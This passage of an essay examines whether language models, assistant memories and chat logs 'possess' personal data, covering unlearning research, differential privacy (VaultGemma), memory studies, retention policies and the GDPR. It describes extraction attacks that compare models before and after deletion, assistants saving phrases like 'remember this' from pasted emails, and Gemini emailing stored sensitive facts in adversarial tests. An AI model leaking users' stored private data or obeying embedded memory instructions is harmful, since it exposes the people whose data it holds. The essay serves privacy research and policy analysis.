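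They also built a model in which the information was certain to survive unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Its accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining it on some of them brought accuracy back up to 83%. A model can therefore do little better than guessing and still contain nearly all the information that unlearning was meant to remove.

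Mira's number was in the main training data, where unlearning worked worst. But the historical dates in the experiment were facts the model had learned well. Her number, which appeared once and was learned only weakly, might be easier to remove, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

Later work mostly confirms the 2024 result. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested six standard unlearning methods and four newer ones. In one experiment, a model started with 78.9% accuracy on the material it was meant to forget. A version of gradient ascent designed to keep the model's other outputs stable reduced this to between 66% and 71%, and one round of retraining on the same material brought it back to about 77%.

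Recovery after retraining on the deleted material is limited evidence that a model kept the knowledge, because the retraining may have taught it again. Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they also restored performance with unrelated text, though more slowly. They conclude that most unlearning hides information instead of erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains this by proposing that these methods suppress the final stage, where the model turns its internal states into words, but leave the knowledge in those states.

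But Xu and colleagues also found that some models permanently lost the information, along with much of their general ability, after many deletion requests in a row with aggressive settings. In one case, the forgetting seemed both permanent and confined to its target. So altering the weights may remove information, but a developer can't yet be sure it has worked.

### Comparing the model before and after

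Retraining from scratch avoids these doubts about the new model, but it can make the deleted data easier to extract for anyone who kept the old one. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of models trained with and without certain texts. The differences give clues to the missing text.

One of their experiments used 1,000 invented medical records. The attacker knew a few details about a patient, such as a name and date of birth, and tried to recover the rest of the record. The model after deletion never gave an exact match by itself. The model from before deletion gave one 14% of the time, and using both raised this to 21%. Deletion therefore helped an attacker who had both models, because comparing them gave clues to what had been removed, much as comparing this year's phone book with last year's shows who asked to be left out.

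Wu and colleagues deleted data from a final round of training, and both of their models started from the same pretrained weights. A developer that retrained a large model from the beginning would change much more than one post, so comparing the two models might reveal less. But deliberately adding even ten times as much unrelated text as was deleted only slightly reduced the attacker's success. Adding random noise during training worked better, but at the strength needed, the model learned hardly anything from the remaining data.

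So if the developer had published the model's weights, Mira's request could make her number easier to find, because copies of the old model would stay in circulation. A developer that had kept the weights private could avoid this by deleting the old model. On the possession-based view it would have to do that anyway, since a company that retrains its model but archives the previous version still has her data.

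### Differential privacy

The remaining option is to keep the model from retaining Mira's number in the first place. A developer can delete phone numbers from the training data, but will miss some. Differential privacy limits what a model can retain from any single item, even if nobody has noticed that the item is private.

It is a property of a training procedure. Take two sets of training data that are identical except that *D* includes Mira's post and *D′* doesn't. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

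Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. *S* might be all the models that give Mira's number in answer to a particular prompt. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times likelier her post can make any such result, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance on top. If both were zero, her post would make no difference at all, but neither would anyone else's, and the model would learn nothing. Many researchers define approximate unlearning with the same inequality, putting the altered model on one side and the retrained one on the other. A differentially private model is in effect close to having unlearned every item in advance.

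The usual way to achieve this is to change each step of training. The program calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, adds up the changes for a large batch of examples and adds random noise. The effect of Mira's post is then hard to tell from the noise, but the model still learns patterns that thousands of posts share.

Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, including one sequence in the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. In the earlier example, a million queries had a 63% chance of revealing Mira's number, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. If her post had appeared once in VaultGemma's training data, and the model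 could otherwise only guess, the guarantee would cap that chance at about 0.07%.

The guarantee covers individual sequences, though, rather than people. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count separately, and that their sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. Each copy multiplies the permitted factor by 7.4, so seven copies of Mira's post would allow a factor of about 1.2 million. This is only an upper limit, and when they tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, they detected no memorisation, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy showed some. But to guarantee anything to Mira herself, a developer would have to know which texts are about her, which Desfontaines considers impossible for data scraped from the open web.

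Differential privacy greatly reduces performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model without differential privacy. On an easy science test, it scored 52% to Gemma's 71%. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement adds that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

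VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, about 40% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50% for both Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is larger than VaultGemma but was trained on the same mixture of data.

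In another experiment, they trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. This loss is hard to avoid, because the training procedure handles private facts and obscure public ones the same way. If Mira's number and the capital of a small island each appear once, a method that keeps the model from learning the number will also keep it from learning the capital.

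Whether private training is worth the loss in performance depends partly on one's theory of privacy. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) criticizes private training for defending against someone who holds the weights when a deployed model exposes only its outputs. For an access theorist, this is a reasonable complaint, since the developer sacrifices a lot of performance to protect weights that hardly anyone will try to read. On the possession-based view, the contents of the weights are exactly what needs protecting.

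Private training also protects only the training data. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports an experiment in which the method gave no measurable protection to text that users typed into the finished model. Private training would not protect Mira in the memory and log versions of her case.

### When a fact is too hard to recover

Unlearning may leave a trace of Mira's number that someone could recover only with a lot of work. The possession-based view concerns data in a form that others could read, so it needs a limit on how much work recovery can take before the data no longer counts as readable. A similar question arises in European data protection law. As Nolte and colleagues explain, whether a model counts as personal data depends partly on the effort needed to retrieve the data, including cost and time.

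One possible answer is to compare the model with other sources. If a web search finds Mira's number in seconds and extracting it from the weights takes a week, the weights give the developer nothing useful, and it seems odd to say that the developer possesses her number.

However, this gives the wrong results as a test of possession. A man with an old phone book in his attic has Mira's number, even if looking it up online would be quicker. The test also makes possession depend on what other people do. If Mira deletes her forum post to protect her privacy and no other source remains, the weights become the easiest place to find her number, so the developer would come to possess it because of her deletion, without having done anything.

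A better comparison is with someone who has no record of her and can only guess. The developer possesses the number if having the weights makes it much easier to find than it would be for that person. A developer that has only added a filter clearly still possesses the number, because switching the filter off takes no effort. So does a developer whose unlearning can be undone by brief retraining on a few hundred other facts. But a model trained with VaultGemma's guarantee on a single copy of her post offers so little advantage over guessing that it would be hard to call that possession. How easily people could find the number elsewhere affects how much harm the developer's copy could do, not whether the developer possesses it.

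On this test, possession also depends on what people know how to do. A company that stores an encrypted file without the key doesn't have the contents in a form it can read, but it will if someone publishes the key. Similarly, if a developer has suppressed Mira's number so that no known method can extract it from the model, it can truthfully tell her that it no longer has her number. It can't truthfully say that it never will again, because someone may discover a method that works.

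## Agent memory and conversation logs

A provider clearly possesses Mira's number when it appears in the assistant's notes or in the provider's copy of her conversation. Both are ordinary text linked to her account, and an employee with permission could search them. It can be hard to say whether a developer possesses the number when the weights contain only a faint trace of it.

Whether the provider wrongs her by keeping these records is a separate question. Mira gave the provider the facts herself, so a defender of the possession-based view has to ask whether she also agreed to let it keep them. A defender of the access-based view has to assume that the records stay unread, and how safe that is to assume depends on how memory and logs work.

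### What an assistant saves

Users can tell an assistant to remember something, but they rarely do. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users who donated copies of their data obtained under their European right of access. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about them, and only 84 (4%) followed a request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways. Such requests would probably still be rare if those were counted.

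In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of ChatGPT in which the model could call a separate tool while answering a message and pass it a sentence to store as a note. They call memory "derived" data because the note is usually the model's paraphrase of what the user wrote. They point out that users don't know in advance whether a message will produce a note or what the note will say.

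OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT wouldn't save sensitive facts unless a user asked it to. But Dash and colleagues found health information in the ChatGPT memories of 35% of participants. The 35% figure is approximate, because they classified the memories with a language model whose labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. Their estimate that 28% of the memories contain personal data is surely too low under European law, because almost any note that describes someone and sits in that person's account is personal data.

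Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, ran a more controlled test. They invented two people, gave each about 83 personal attributes with values an assistant would be unlikely to guess, and worked these into ordinary requests to the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. They never asked the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chats, looked at the memory pages and asked the assistants about each attribute. ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83 attributes, and Claude had kept 26, the fewest of the five.

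In a second round, they pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and asked for help with the text. Claude had saved no identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the first round, but now it saved half of them. A user who pastes in an email saying "remember my new number" probably wants help with the email, and may never learn that the assistant took the phrase as an instruction.

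### How a saved fact reaches a later conversation

Chatting with a model doesn't change its weights, so a saved note has no effect until the system puts it into the text that the model reads. According to *PersistBench* (2026), prompts that users have extracted suggest that assistants usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT is more selective and looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response. ChatGPT may list its sources below the answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

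If the system adds the notes to the model's context at the start of a conversation, the model processes the fact that Mira is ill even when she wants a recipe or a letter to her landlord. It then has to leave her illness out of every answer where it doesn't belong.

A 2025 benchmark called CIMemories tests whether models withhold personal data that would be inappropriate to share in a given task. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the model receives an invented user's profile with more than 100 attributes, then carries out tasks such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which attributes would be inappropriate to share in each task, such as medical history in the loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that violation rates for individual attributes reached 69% in the worst result on leading models. Newer models have since replaced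 those tested. If the assistant only drafts the application, the user can still remove inappropriate details before sending it.

Jarin and colleagues removed that safeguard in tests that let Gemini send emails itself. In 31.9% of trials, the email revealed the targeted stored fact, although nobody had mentioned it in the current conversation. Gemini sent out 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a miscarriage and an immigration status, though it mostly withheld identifiers. The prompts were meant to draw these facts out, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

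But even a low rate of disclosure adds up. Suppose an assistant mentions Mira's illness in the wrong place once in every thousand tasks, and she gives it five tasks a day. The chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 1 − 0.999^1825, or about 84%. A provider may truthfully say that its assistant has never revealed her illness, but if the assistant reads the note every day, it could still reveal it later.

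### What deleting a memory deletes

Li and colleagues examined the privacy controls of six chatbot platforms between November 2024 and January 2025. Most had only what they call local effects. On ChatGPT, for example, deleting a memory left the original conversation in place. On Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters, "Remove" hid a character and its chats without erasing them. Only the option to delete all chat history, which four platforms offered, consistently worked across a whole account.

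The platforms have changed since then, but OpenAI's current instructions follow the same pattern. To remove one remembered fact, Mira would have to delete the saved memory and every chat or uploaded file that contains the fact. If it is also in a Gmail account she has connected to ChatGPT, she would have to disconnect the account. Turning memory off doesn't delete her past chats, and if she turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. OpenAI may also keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

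Mira can delete only what she can find. In the first round of tests by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 facts it had kept, and Gemini and Copilot showed none of theirs. Some of the hidden facts may have come from the deleted chats, if the companies hadn't finished removing them, so the test may exaggerate how much the memory pages leave out.

Jarin and colleagues then deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. After the first round, ChatGPT still answered 26.7% of direct questions correctly, Copilot 23.8% and Replika, a companion app, 13.4%. Claude answered 0.6% correctly and Gemini none. The researchers conclude that deletion is unreliable. Their test shows that facts can still be available 48 hours after a user deletes them, but OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat, and the test doesn't show that facts remain after that.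 Copilot's figure after the second round was only 1.9%, which suggests that it doesn't simply ignore deletions.

For at least two days, the assistant could still have repeated a fact to some users who had deleted it. If holding Mira's data is acceptable because she consented, she needs a working way to withdraw that consent. A delete button doesn't give her one as long as her illness still appears in the assistant's answers.

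### What happens to the logs

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, including Anthropic after it changed its policy that September. The evidence for Amazon was a notice inside its chatbot, because its written policies didn't mention the subject. The companies usually exclude business customers' chats. Only Microsoft said that it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

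How long a log lasts depends on what the user and others do with it. The table lists OpenAI's current rules, from its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the 2025 rules of Anthropic and Google, as reported by King and colleagues and by Mireshghallah and Li.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Chats it may keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified, or needed for security or legal reasons |
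| Anthropic | Up to 5 years, or 30 days if the user opts out of training | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, and chats the user rated for up to 10 |
| Google | 18 months by default | Chats that a person has reviewed, for up to 3 years |

When a user rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, even if the user deletes them.

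These reviews matter most to the access-based view because people read the chats. King and colleagues found that Google and OpenAI both say they use human reviewers, and that Google warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the data.

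Google separates reviewed chats from the user's account, so a reviewer who reads that some nameless person is ill has arguably learned nothing about Mira. But Mira typed her phone number into the conversation, so removing her account name wouldn't make it anonymous. She also can't find out whether anyone has read it, so if the access theory is right, she can't tell whether she has lost any privacy.

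### The order to keep deleted chats

A provider may also lose the power to decide what happens to its logs. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT did with their articles. The order affected ordinary users, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. As Mireshghallah and Li point out, these users could no longer delete their data, although business customers whose contracts ruled out retention were exempt.

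The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample first and hand over only the relevant conversations. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He reasoned that the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, that de-identification and the court's confidentiality rules protected users, and that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped.

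Suppose Mira deleted her conversation in June 2025. OpenAI would still have held it for months, probably unread. This is a purer case of simply holding data than the original log version, because deleting the conversation withdrew any permission she had given. A defender of the possession-based view can say that she suffered a continuing loss of privacy against her express wishes. But it is hard to blame OpenAI for obeying a court, so the court or the publishers would have to be responsible for any wrong, unless the needs of the lawsuit justified keeping the conversation.

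On the access-based view, nothing happened to her unless her conversation was in the sample and someone read it. With tens of billions of logs, the chance that any one conversation was sampled is at most about one in a thousand. De-identification should have removed her name and number, but King and colleagues doubt that it can make chats fully anonymous, since what people say about their lives can identify them. Users may care more about this protection than about who reads their chats. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a survey in which 300 ChatGPT users judged invented cases, and safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did.

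Judge Stein's comparison with wiretaps is fair in that users chose to type their messages. But users who deleted messages also made a choice, and the order overrode it. Even a provider that sincerely promises not to look at the messages can't promise that nobody else will.

### Being remembered by a friend or a doctor

People don't usually object when someone they confide in remembers what they said. If Mira tells a friend about her illness, she would be hurt if the friend had forgotten by the following week. Nobody thinks the friend wrongs Mira by having this information. Mira chose to tell both her friend and the assistant, so a defender of the possession-based view needs something other than her choice to explain why the assistant wrongs her and the friend doesn't.

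Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) note in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* that assistants can store and analyse what people tell them indefinitely, and that the companies that run them may have access to it. Yet fluent, friendly conversation encourages people to treat an assistant somewhat like a companion, and studies suggest that they disclose more as they grow used to it. Register and colleagues stress that this can happen even if the relationship isn't real. They also point out that someone who confides willingly controls the information at that moment but may have little control over it afterwards.

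That last point is also true of friends, who can gossip. But a friend can't help remembering, forgets most of the details within a year, and has no transcript that an employer could search or a court could demand. Confiding in an assistant is more like confiding in a friend whose employer keeps a recording of every conversation. Most people would want to know about the recording before they said anything, however much they trusted the friend.

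A doctor is a closer comparison, because doctors deliberately record what patients tell them and keep the notes for years. Other staff can often read the notes, and courts can sometimes obtain them. So keeping a lasting, readable record of someone's illness can't be wrong in itself. It is probably acceptable because the doctor keeps the notes mainly to treat the patient, under a duty of confidentiality with familiar exceptions, such as a serious danger to someone's life. A provider keeps Mira's log partly for her benefit and partly for its own, and it can change many of the terms. When Anthropic began using consumer chats for training by default in 2025, users who objected had to opt out. Many patients would leave a doctor who announced plans to use their notes to develop a commercial product unless they objected.

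An assistant might protect privacy better than a doctor in one respect, though. Register and colleagues describe the possibility of "accessless" care, in which a patient gets help without anyone learning what is wrong. A human therapist can't offer this, but an AI therapist could if it can't itself gain access in the sense that matters and the provider keeps the information away from people. For someone too ashamed of an illness to tell another person, this could matter more than the retention policy. An access theorist has a strong reason to welcome such a service, whereas on the possession-based view the patient has given up some privacy as soon as the provider stores a readable record. But the service would need much stricter limits on who can read the logs than most chatbot users get now.

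### Whether confiding is consent

Telling someone a fact often means agreeing that they may keep a record of it. A patient who describes her symptoms knows that the doctor will write them down, and she accepts this by continuing to talk. She can consent without signing anything because both of them know the doctor is keeping a record.

Whether the same is true of Mira depends on what she knew. If she turned on Claude's setting for remembering health information, she consented to the note. If ChatGPT saved a note about her illness while she was asking for a recipe, she may not have made any decision about it. The high share of memories saved automatically suggests the second situation is far more common.

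A provider could reply that memory is an advertised feature, that users can switch it off, and that most of them like not having to repeat themselves. When Li and colleagues examined ChatGPT, it also displayed a "memory updated" label when it saved something. This is a reasonable defence for regular users. Someone who has seen that label fifty times and keeps confiding in the assistant has accepted that it remembers things, just as people accept that their friends do.

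But people can accept only what they have some reason to expect. A user who knows about the memory page has reason to expect the notes on it, and much less reason to expect the ones it leaves out. It is even harder to argue that she consented to the log. Suppose Claude gives Mira useful advice about her illness and she presses the thumbs-up button. Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic could keep the conversation for up to ten years. She meant that the answer was good, and it would be absurd to treat this as a decision to let Anthropic keep the conversation that long. King and colleagues make a similar point about training, since most people never change a default setting and few understand what it permits.

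A user's consent doesn't justify storing information about someone else. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to support her sister, and the assistant saves a note that the user's sister Mira is ill. Mira may have no complaint against her sister, because people often discuss their relatives' troubles with friends and doctors. But she never agreed to let the company keep the note, and she has no account from which to delete it.

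## Whether the GDPR treats a model as holding personal data, and what erasure requires

Mira has no account with the company that stored her sister's note about her, but European law still gives her rights against it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects the person the data describes. It exempts purely personal activities, and that exemption applies to her sister but not to the company. If the company offers its assistant in the EU and Mira lives there, she can ask what data it holds about her and, under certain conditions, have that data erased.

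Notes and logs about Mira are plainly personal data. It is less clear whether her GDPR rights apply to the model's weights, because those rights cover only personal data and European authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model contains any.

### Storage counts as processing

The GDPR applies when someone processes personal data, and it defines processing as any operation on the data, including storage. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, paraphrases processing as "doing something with the personal data" and lists examples from collecting and storing to sharing and destroying. The Commission is the lead regulator for the many technology companies that have their European headquarters in Ireland.

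A provider that keeps Mira's log in a locked archive is processing her data every day, even if nobody opens the archive. It needs a legal basis for this, such as her consent or a legitimate interest. It also has to keep the log secure and, once the log has served its purpose, delete it or remove what identifies her. If the provider carelessly keeps the log for years after that, it breaks the law even if nobody has read it.

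The European Court of Human Rights, which isn't an EU court and applies a different treaty, takes a similar view of government files. In 1981 a woman at the Soviet embassy in Bern phoned a Swiss businessman named Amann to order a hair-removal device. The Swiss authorities intercepted the call and filled in a card on him for their security index. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the court held that storing the card interfered with his right to respect for private life, whether or not anyone later used it.

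The GDPR is weaker evidence for the possession-based view than it seems. It requires a company to justify holding data, but doesn't treat justified holding as wrong. An access theorist can also support rules on storage, because data that isn't kept can't be read later. A law against storing petrol in a flat is similarly meant to prevent harm, and doesn't imply that the petrol has already hurt the neighbours.

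*Amann* is harder to explain as a precaution, because the court found an interference with the right itself. But governments can justify an interference. A secret police file also differs from a company's backup, because the government wrote Amann's card out of interest in him.

### When a person can demand erasure

Article 17 gives a person the right to have data erased "without undue delay" if at least one of these conditions holds:

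- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. (An objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing.)
- The company processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the company to erase it.
- The company collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

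The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, archives and research, and legal claims. The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American order like the one that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats would not qualify. A company might still rely on the exception for legal claims.

In the memory version, Mira has a good case for erasure if she consented to the note and then withdraws her consent. In the log version, she can argue that the provider no longer needs the conversation, but the provider might answer that it flagged the conversation and still needs it to investigate misuse.

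Mira never consented in the weights version, so the developer would probably rely on legitimate interests. Under the EDPB's three-step test, the developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and Mira's interests must not outweigh it. Building a chatbot can pass the first step. Necessity is harder to show, because the developer could have stripped phone numbers from the forum posts before training and built much the same chatbot. For the balancing step, the EDPB asks what people could reasonably expect, given where they posted and whether they knew their data was online at all. That favours Mira, who was writing for other patients.

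If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the person the data is about has a right to object. Objecting could lead to erasure if the weights contain personal data.

Because her illness is health data, Article 9 also prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB points out that being publicly accessible isn't enough. It cites a 2023 judgment against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the person had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A post on an open forum might meet that test, but one on a forum that only registered patients can read would probably not.

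### Hamburg's argument that models contain no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection in July 2024, argues that language models store no personal data. It accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, as must a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But it says that merely storing a model isn't processing personal data, so a company could keep one on its server without data protection law applying.

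The argument starts from tokens. A typical tokeniser splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anybody. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü" in at least some contexts, but the paper regards this as a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The same fragment can also appear in unrelated words, as "ogen" does in "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in personal data) and "gelogen" ("lied").

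It then compares tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. A library card number is only a string of digits, but its purpose is to identify one reader, and someone with the library's database can find out who. Tokens and the learned relations between them have no such function. The paper concludes that they don't "relate" to a person in the sense the GDPR requires, however effective an attack on the model might be.

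This reasoning would also imply that an ordinary text file holds no personal data. A file containing Mia Müller's name and address consists of letters, stored as ones and zeros, and none of them is about her. Yet the file clearly contains personal data, because the information lies in how the letters are combined. If a model has learned that a particular ten digits are very likely to follow Mira's name and the opening of her post, it has learned something about Mira rather than about how phone numbers work in general.

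The paper is more convincing when it rejects a comparison between weights and encrypted files. Anyone with the key can recover the whole text of an encrypted file, whereas no key restores a model's whole training set. But Mira can have a complaint even if only her own post is recoverable. In 2023 the Danish authority had reached a conclusion like Hamburg's by comparing a model to a statistical report, and the same reply applies. A report on patients' average age contains no personal data, but adding one patient's phone number in a footnote would change that.

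The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection also argues that personal data is hard to extract from a model. Under the Court's 2016 judgment in *Breyer*, which was about IP addresses, a means of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The Commissioner says extraction attacks take rare expertise and may be illegal under German criminal law if they break through technical safeguards. They also require a copy of the training data, since otherwise nobody can tell a memorised phone number from an invented one.

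Most chatbot users are in that position, but the developer isn't, because it has the training data, permission to test its own model and staff who know how to do it. A rule based on what the holder could find out with reasonable effort is therefore least favourable to developers, the holders Mira most wants to complain about. The paper also describes extraction as happening with fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular task, although researchers had extracted contact details from GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

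If the Hamburg paper is right, Mira can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot said about her, but she has no right to have the model itself changed. It would also follow that a company that buys a model from a developer who trained it illegally doesn't break the law just by using it. Oddly, the paper still advises companies to install filters against the extraction of personal data, even though it questions whether the output would be personal data that the model had stored.

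### The Board's answer

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common European position. In its opinion, adopted that December, the EDPB rejected Hamburg's general claim and left national authorities to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

A model designed to produce personal data can't be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. For other models, including ordinary chatbots, the EDPB considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and how likely it is that someone could get such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are "insignificant", taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely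 to use.

The opinion answers Hamburg's argument about tokens, though it doesn't mention them. It says that information can relate to a person even when the encoding hides the connection, as long as software can recover it.

The likelihood also has to be insignificant for "any data subject", so one person's extractable phone number is enough to bring a model under the GDPR. Going by the extraction results, a large model trained on unfiltered web text would probably fail this test. Such a model may still hold nothing about Mira, since the extractable number may belong to someone else.

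The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". Hamburg's paper mentions a study that spent about $200 on 25 million queries. At that price, it would cost $8 to run the million queries that would probably bring out Mira's one-in-a-million number. An authority could still fairly call the likelihood insignificant, because her number would be hidden among a great many wrong ones. It could hardly do so for a number that comes out one time in six.

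The opinion also puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that says its model is anonymous must document why, and an authority that can't confirm that the safeguards worked may find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance. Passing tests against well-known attacks proves only that the model resists those attacks. The developer that trained on Mira's post could not say whether the model held her number. Under Hamburg's approach that uncertainty would not matter, but under the EDPB's it could leave the developer unable to show compliance.

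The same goes for models trained unlawfully. If a model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it should have made appropriate checks on whether the developer obtained the data illegally. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the illegal training doesn't make later use unlawful. The developer can still face penalties for the training.

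### Possession that depends on possible access

Under the EDPB's test, whether the model legally contains Mira's number depends on how likely it is that someone could extract it. The test doesn't fully match either theory of privacy. It isn't access-based, because it doesn't require that anyone has learned the number. Of the kinds of control that philosophers distinguish, it comes closest to republican control, which a person loses as soon as others are able to get the information.

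Whether a model counts as anonymous can depend on who has access to it. The EDPB says that the conclusion may differ between a public model, which strangers can attack with any method, and an internal one that only employees can reach. If a hospital keeps an anonymous model on a machine that twelve people use and later publishes the weights, the model might then contain personal data, even though the weights haven't changed.

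This is strange on the possession-based view, since the man with the old phone book in his attic has Mira's number whether or not he has visitors. A defender of the test can reply that the developer's own abilities count too. A company can't make its model anonymous merely by restricting access if its engineers are reasonably likely to get the data out themselves. Restricting access only changes how many other people the authority has to consider.

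The answer can also change when someone discovers a new extraction method, because the EDPB tells authorities to consider technological developments.

The test explains why the law should cover a model's weights even if nobody has extracted personal data from them. Once a model fails the test, every duty in the GDPR applies, and the developer can't avoid those duties by showing that nobody has ever asked a question that would reveal the data.

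### Later guidance

Regulators have since spent more effort on keeping personal data out of models than on removing it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner held a public consultation in 2025 on personal data in AI models. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), released in July as a draft for comment, treat scraping as processing as soon as it involves collecting or storing personal data, before any training.

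The draft would have helped Mira at almost every stage. It suggests that developers exclude websites that by their nature contain certain kinds of data, which might well include a patients' forum. After collection, developers could run filters that recognise data by its form, and phone numbers are among the easiest personal data to recognise. The draft also says developers should delete or anonymise what they can as early as possible and take measures against memorisation during development.

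The EDPB is more lenient about sensitive data collected incidentally. Taken literally, an earlier ruling of the Court of Justice means that if someone collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on sensitive data covers the whole collection. That would be very hard on developers, because almost any large scrape of the web contains somebody's diagnosis. The EDPB therefore looks to a 2019 case about search engines, *GC and Others*, in which the Court applied the prohibition within the limits of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". It says this reasoning can be relevant when a developer collects sensitive data incidentally and has taken measures to prevent both its collection and its dissemination. Authorities would still have to consider each case.

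The Data Protection Commission also describes preferring to intervene early. Its September 2026 report covers five years of supervising AI products, mostly through voluntary discussions with companies before launch. It has separate chapters on the legal basis for processing, data minimisation and the right to object. Early intervention makes sense for weights because removing a post from a training set is quick, while nobody yet has an efficient and reliable way to remove it from a trained model.

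### The same question in copyright law

To rule on copyright infringement, courts have had to decide whether a model contains a work. Some of their answers are close to the EDPB's and others to Hamburg's.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians. ICTRecht's *Memorisation and copyright infringement* explains that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics and that memorising them was itself a reproduction. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court took memorisation to mean that the parameters "completely adopt the training data" instead of only extracting information from it.

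Legal critics thought the court had misunderstood the technology. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the possibility of reconstructing a song as enough for infringement, even without a physical copy in the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* makes the narrower point that the court inferred what the model contained solely from evidence of what ChatGPT could be induced to output.

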